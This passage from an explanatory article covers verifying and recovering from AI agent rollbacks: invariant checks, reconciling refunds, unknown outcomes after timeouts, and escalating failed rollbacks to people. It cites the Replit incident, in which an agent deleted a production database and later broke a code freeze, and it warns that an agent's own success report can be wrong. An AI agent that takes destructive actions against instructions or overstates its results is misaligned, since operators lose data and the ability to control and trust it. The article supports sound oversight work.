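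A sensible compromise is for permission to take an action to also cover restoring the exact earlier state, provided nobody has changed the data since. Compensations that move money, overwrite other people's work or contact customers should need separate permission.

### How to confirm the result

Suppose the company runs the agent's faulty join right after the split, before any customer has corrected a name. The resulting table has 100,000 rows, as the original did. Every customer number appears once and no name is blank. A program that checked only these three conditions would report success, although 3,000 names are wrong.

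The surest test is to compare every name with a saved copy. In the IT Brew article, Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC recommends ordinary scripts for critical tasks such as updating a database. A script can save the original state in an "undo file" and record who changed what.

The company can also test invariants, which are facts that should be the same before the action and after the rollback. The total number of words is a better invariant here than the row count, which is a weak one, because the original names contained at least 203,000 words and the joined names contain 200,000. This test needs only one number from before the change. But it can't show which names are wrong, and it would miss an error that replaced one word with another.

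Later edits make the comparison harder. Suppose 150 customers with damaged names correct them before the rollback, 110 by putting back the missing word and 40 by giving a new surname. The table below compares the agent's join with two other rollbacks: reloading the whole backup, and a row-by-row repair that restores the old name only where the customer has not edited it.

| Test | Agent's join | Reloaded backup | Row-by-row repair |
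|---|---|---|---|
| The table has 100,000 rows | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Names that nobody corrected match the saved copy | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| All 150 corrections are still there | Pass | Fail | Pass |

After a correct rollback, exactly 40 names should differ from the saved copy, and each should match a correction in the company's records. A perfect match with the copy would mean that the rollback had erased those 40 customers' changes.

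The programs that use the data also have to work. Replit warns that restoring a database doesn't change an app's code, and rolling back the code doesn't change the live data. If the company restores the full-name column but leaves the new programs running, those programs may look for first-name and last-name columns that no longer exist. Someone should open a customer's page and print a contract before declaring the rollback complete.

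Finally, the company has to reconcile its records with those of outside services. Its email provider's records may show that 2,000 requests went out but only 1,940 explanations, which leaves 60 customers to contact. For payments, the company should match each refund by reference number and amount, and check for refunds missing from either set of records. A refund that appears only in the company's records may never have reached the customer, and one that appears only in the payment provider's records may be a duplicate.

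The acting agent can help with all this, but neither its report nor a log entry showing that an undo step ran should be accepted as proof that the rollback worked. Zhang notes that even complete records don't prove that an outside service behaved honestly.

### When nobody knows what happened

Suppose the system asks a payment service to refund $80, and the connection times out. The request may never have arrived, the service may have refused it, or the service may have paid the refund and its reply was lost. The company can't tell which happened from the timeout alone.

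If the system assumes that the refund failed and tries three more times, the customer could receive $320. The payment service may recognize the repeats if they carry the same reference number, but a model may write a new number each time, as the repeated payments after a restored checkpoint showed.

Agent libOS logs outside calls so that it won't blindly repeat them, and it marks an outcome as unknown if no clear result comes back. Zhang says a missing reply, a timeout or a crash is never evidence that nothing happened. After a restart, the system may look for a receipt if the developers have given it a way to do so. It also treats a one-time permission as used, and it can flag the whole task for an operator.

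For the refund, the company could resolve the uncertainty like this:

1. Block further attempts to refund this charge, including by customer service staff.
2. Look up the original reference number with the payment service.
3. If the refund went through, record it as complete.
4. If the service confirms that it didn't and that nothing is still waiting, send it again with the same reference number.
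5. If the service can't give a clear answer, pass the case to a person.

An empty result in the second step isn't enough by itself, because the request may still be in a queue. The wait annoys the customer, but the company can continue work that doesn't depend on this refund. It can also repeat steps that are safe to run twice, such as restoring a saved setting that nobody else has changed.

### When the rollback itself fails

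If a rollback stops halfway or finishes with the wrong result, the first response should be to stop the agent and any remaining undo steps. In the saga version of the customer job, for example, the steps after the join delete the split names, which a second attempt would need if the join failed.

Telling the agent to stop may not be enough, so the company should suspend it or remove its access. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that on July 20, days after the deletion, the agent broke another code freeze within seconds.

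Next, someone should copy the damaged state and the logs to preserve the evidence. The damaged table may contain the only record of customers' recent corrections, and a second attempt could destroy it. On Replit, a user who has restored the live database to an earlier moment can go back further but can't go forward again.

Replit's restore tool uses the user's local time, so a time zone mistake can lose data. Suppose a log shows that the damage happened just after 14:05 in universal time (UTC), and a user in Berlin enters 14:05 in December. The tool will restore the database as it was at 13:05 UTC, which loses an extra hour of everyone's work. Replit lets users view old data without changing anything, so they can check the time before restoring.

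Replit warns that changing a database's credentials may also prevent users from viewing its earlier history. If nobody is misusing the password, it is better to look at that history and copy what matters first.

The company may then decide to repair forward, which means fixing the damage with a new change instead of returning to the old state. For the customer table, it could keep the two new columns and use the backup to restore the missing words in damaged names that nobody has corrected. This leaves phone numbers, orders and other later work alone. Repairing forward is often better when people have done a lot of work since the mistake, but the repair needs its own saved copy and check.

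A person should take over if an outcome is still unknown, if the repair requires choosing between losses, or if the failure shows that the agent misunderstood the data. The agent can suggest a new plan but shouldn't run it on its own, since the new plan may rest on the same mistaken belief that made the old one fail.

Whoever takes over needs a list showing which steps finished, which failed and which have an unknown outcome, along with the location of every saved copy and the authority to use those copies. The list should also give the date when the oldest useful copy expires, because with a seven-day recovery window, that copy may expire while people discuss what to do.
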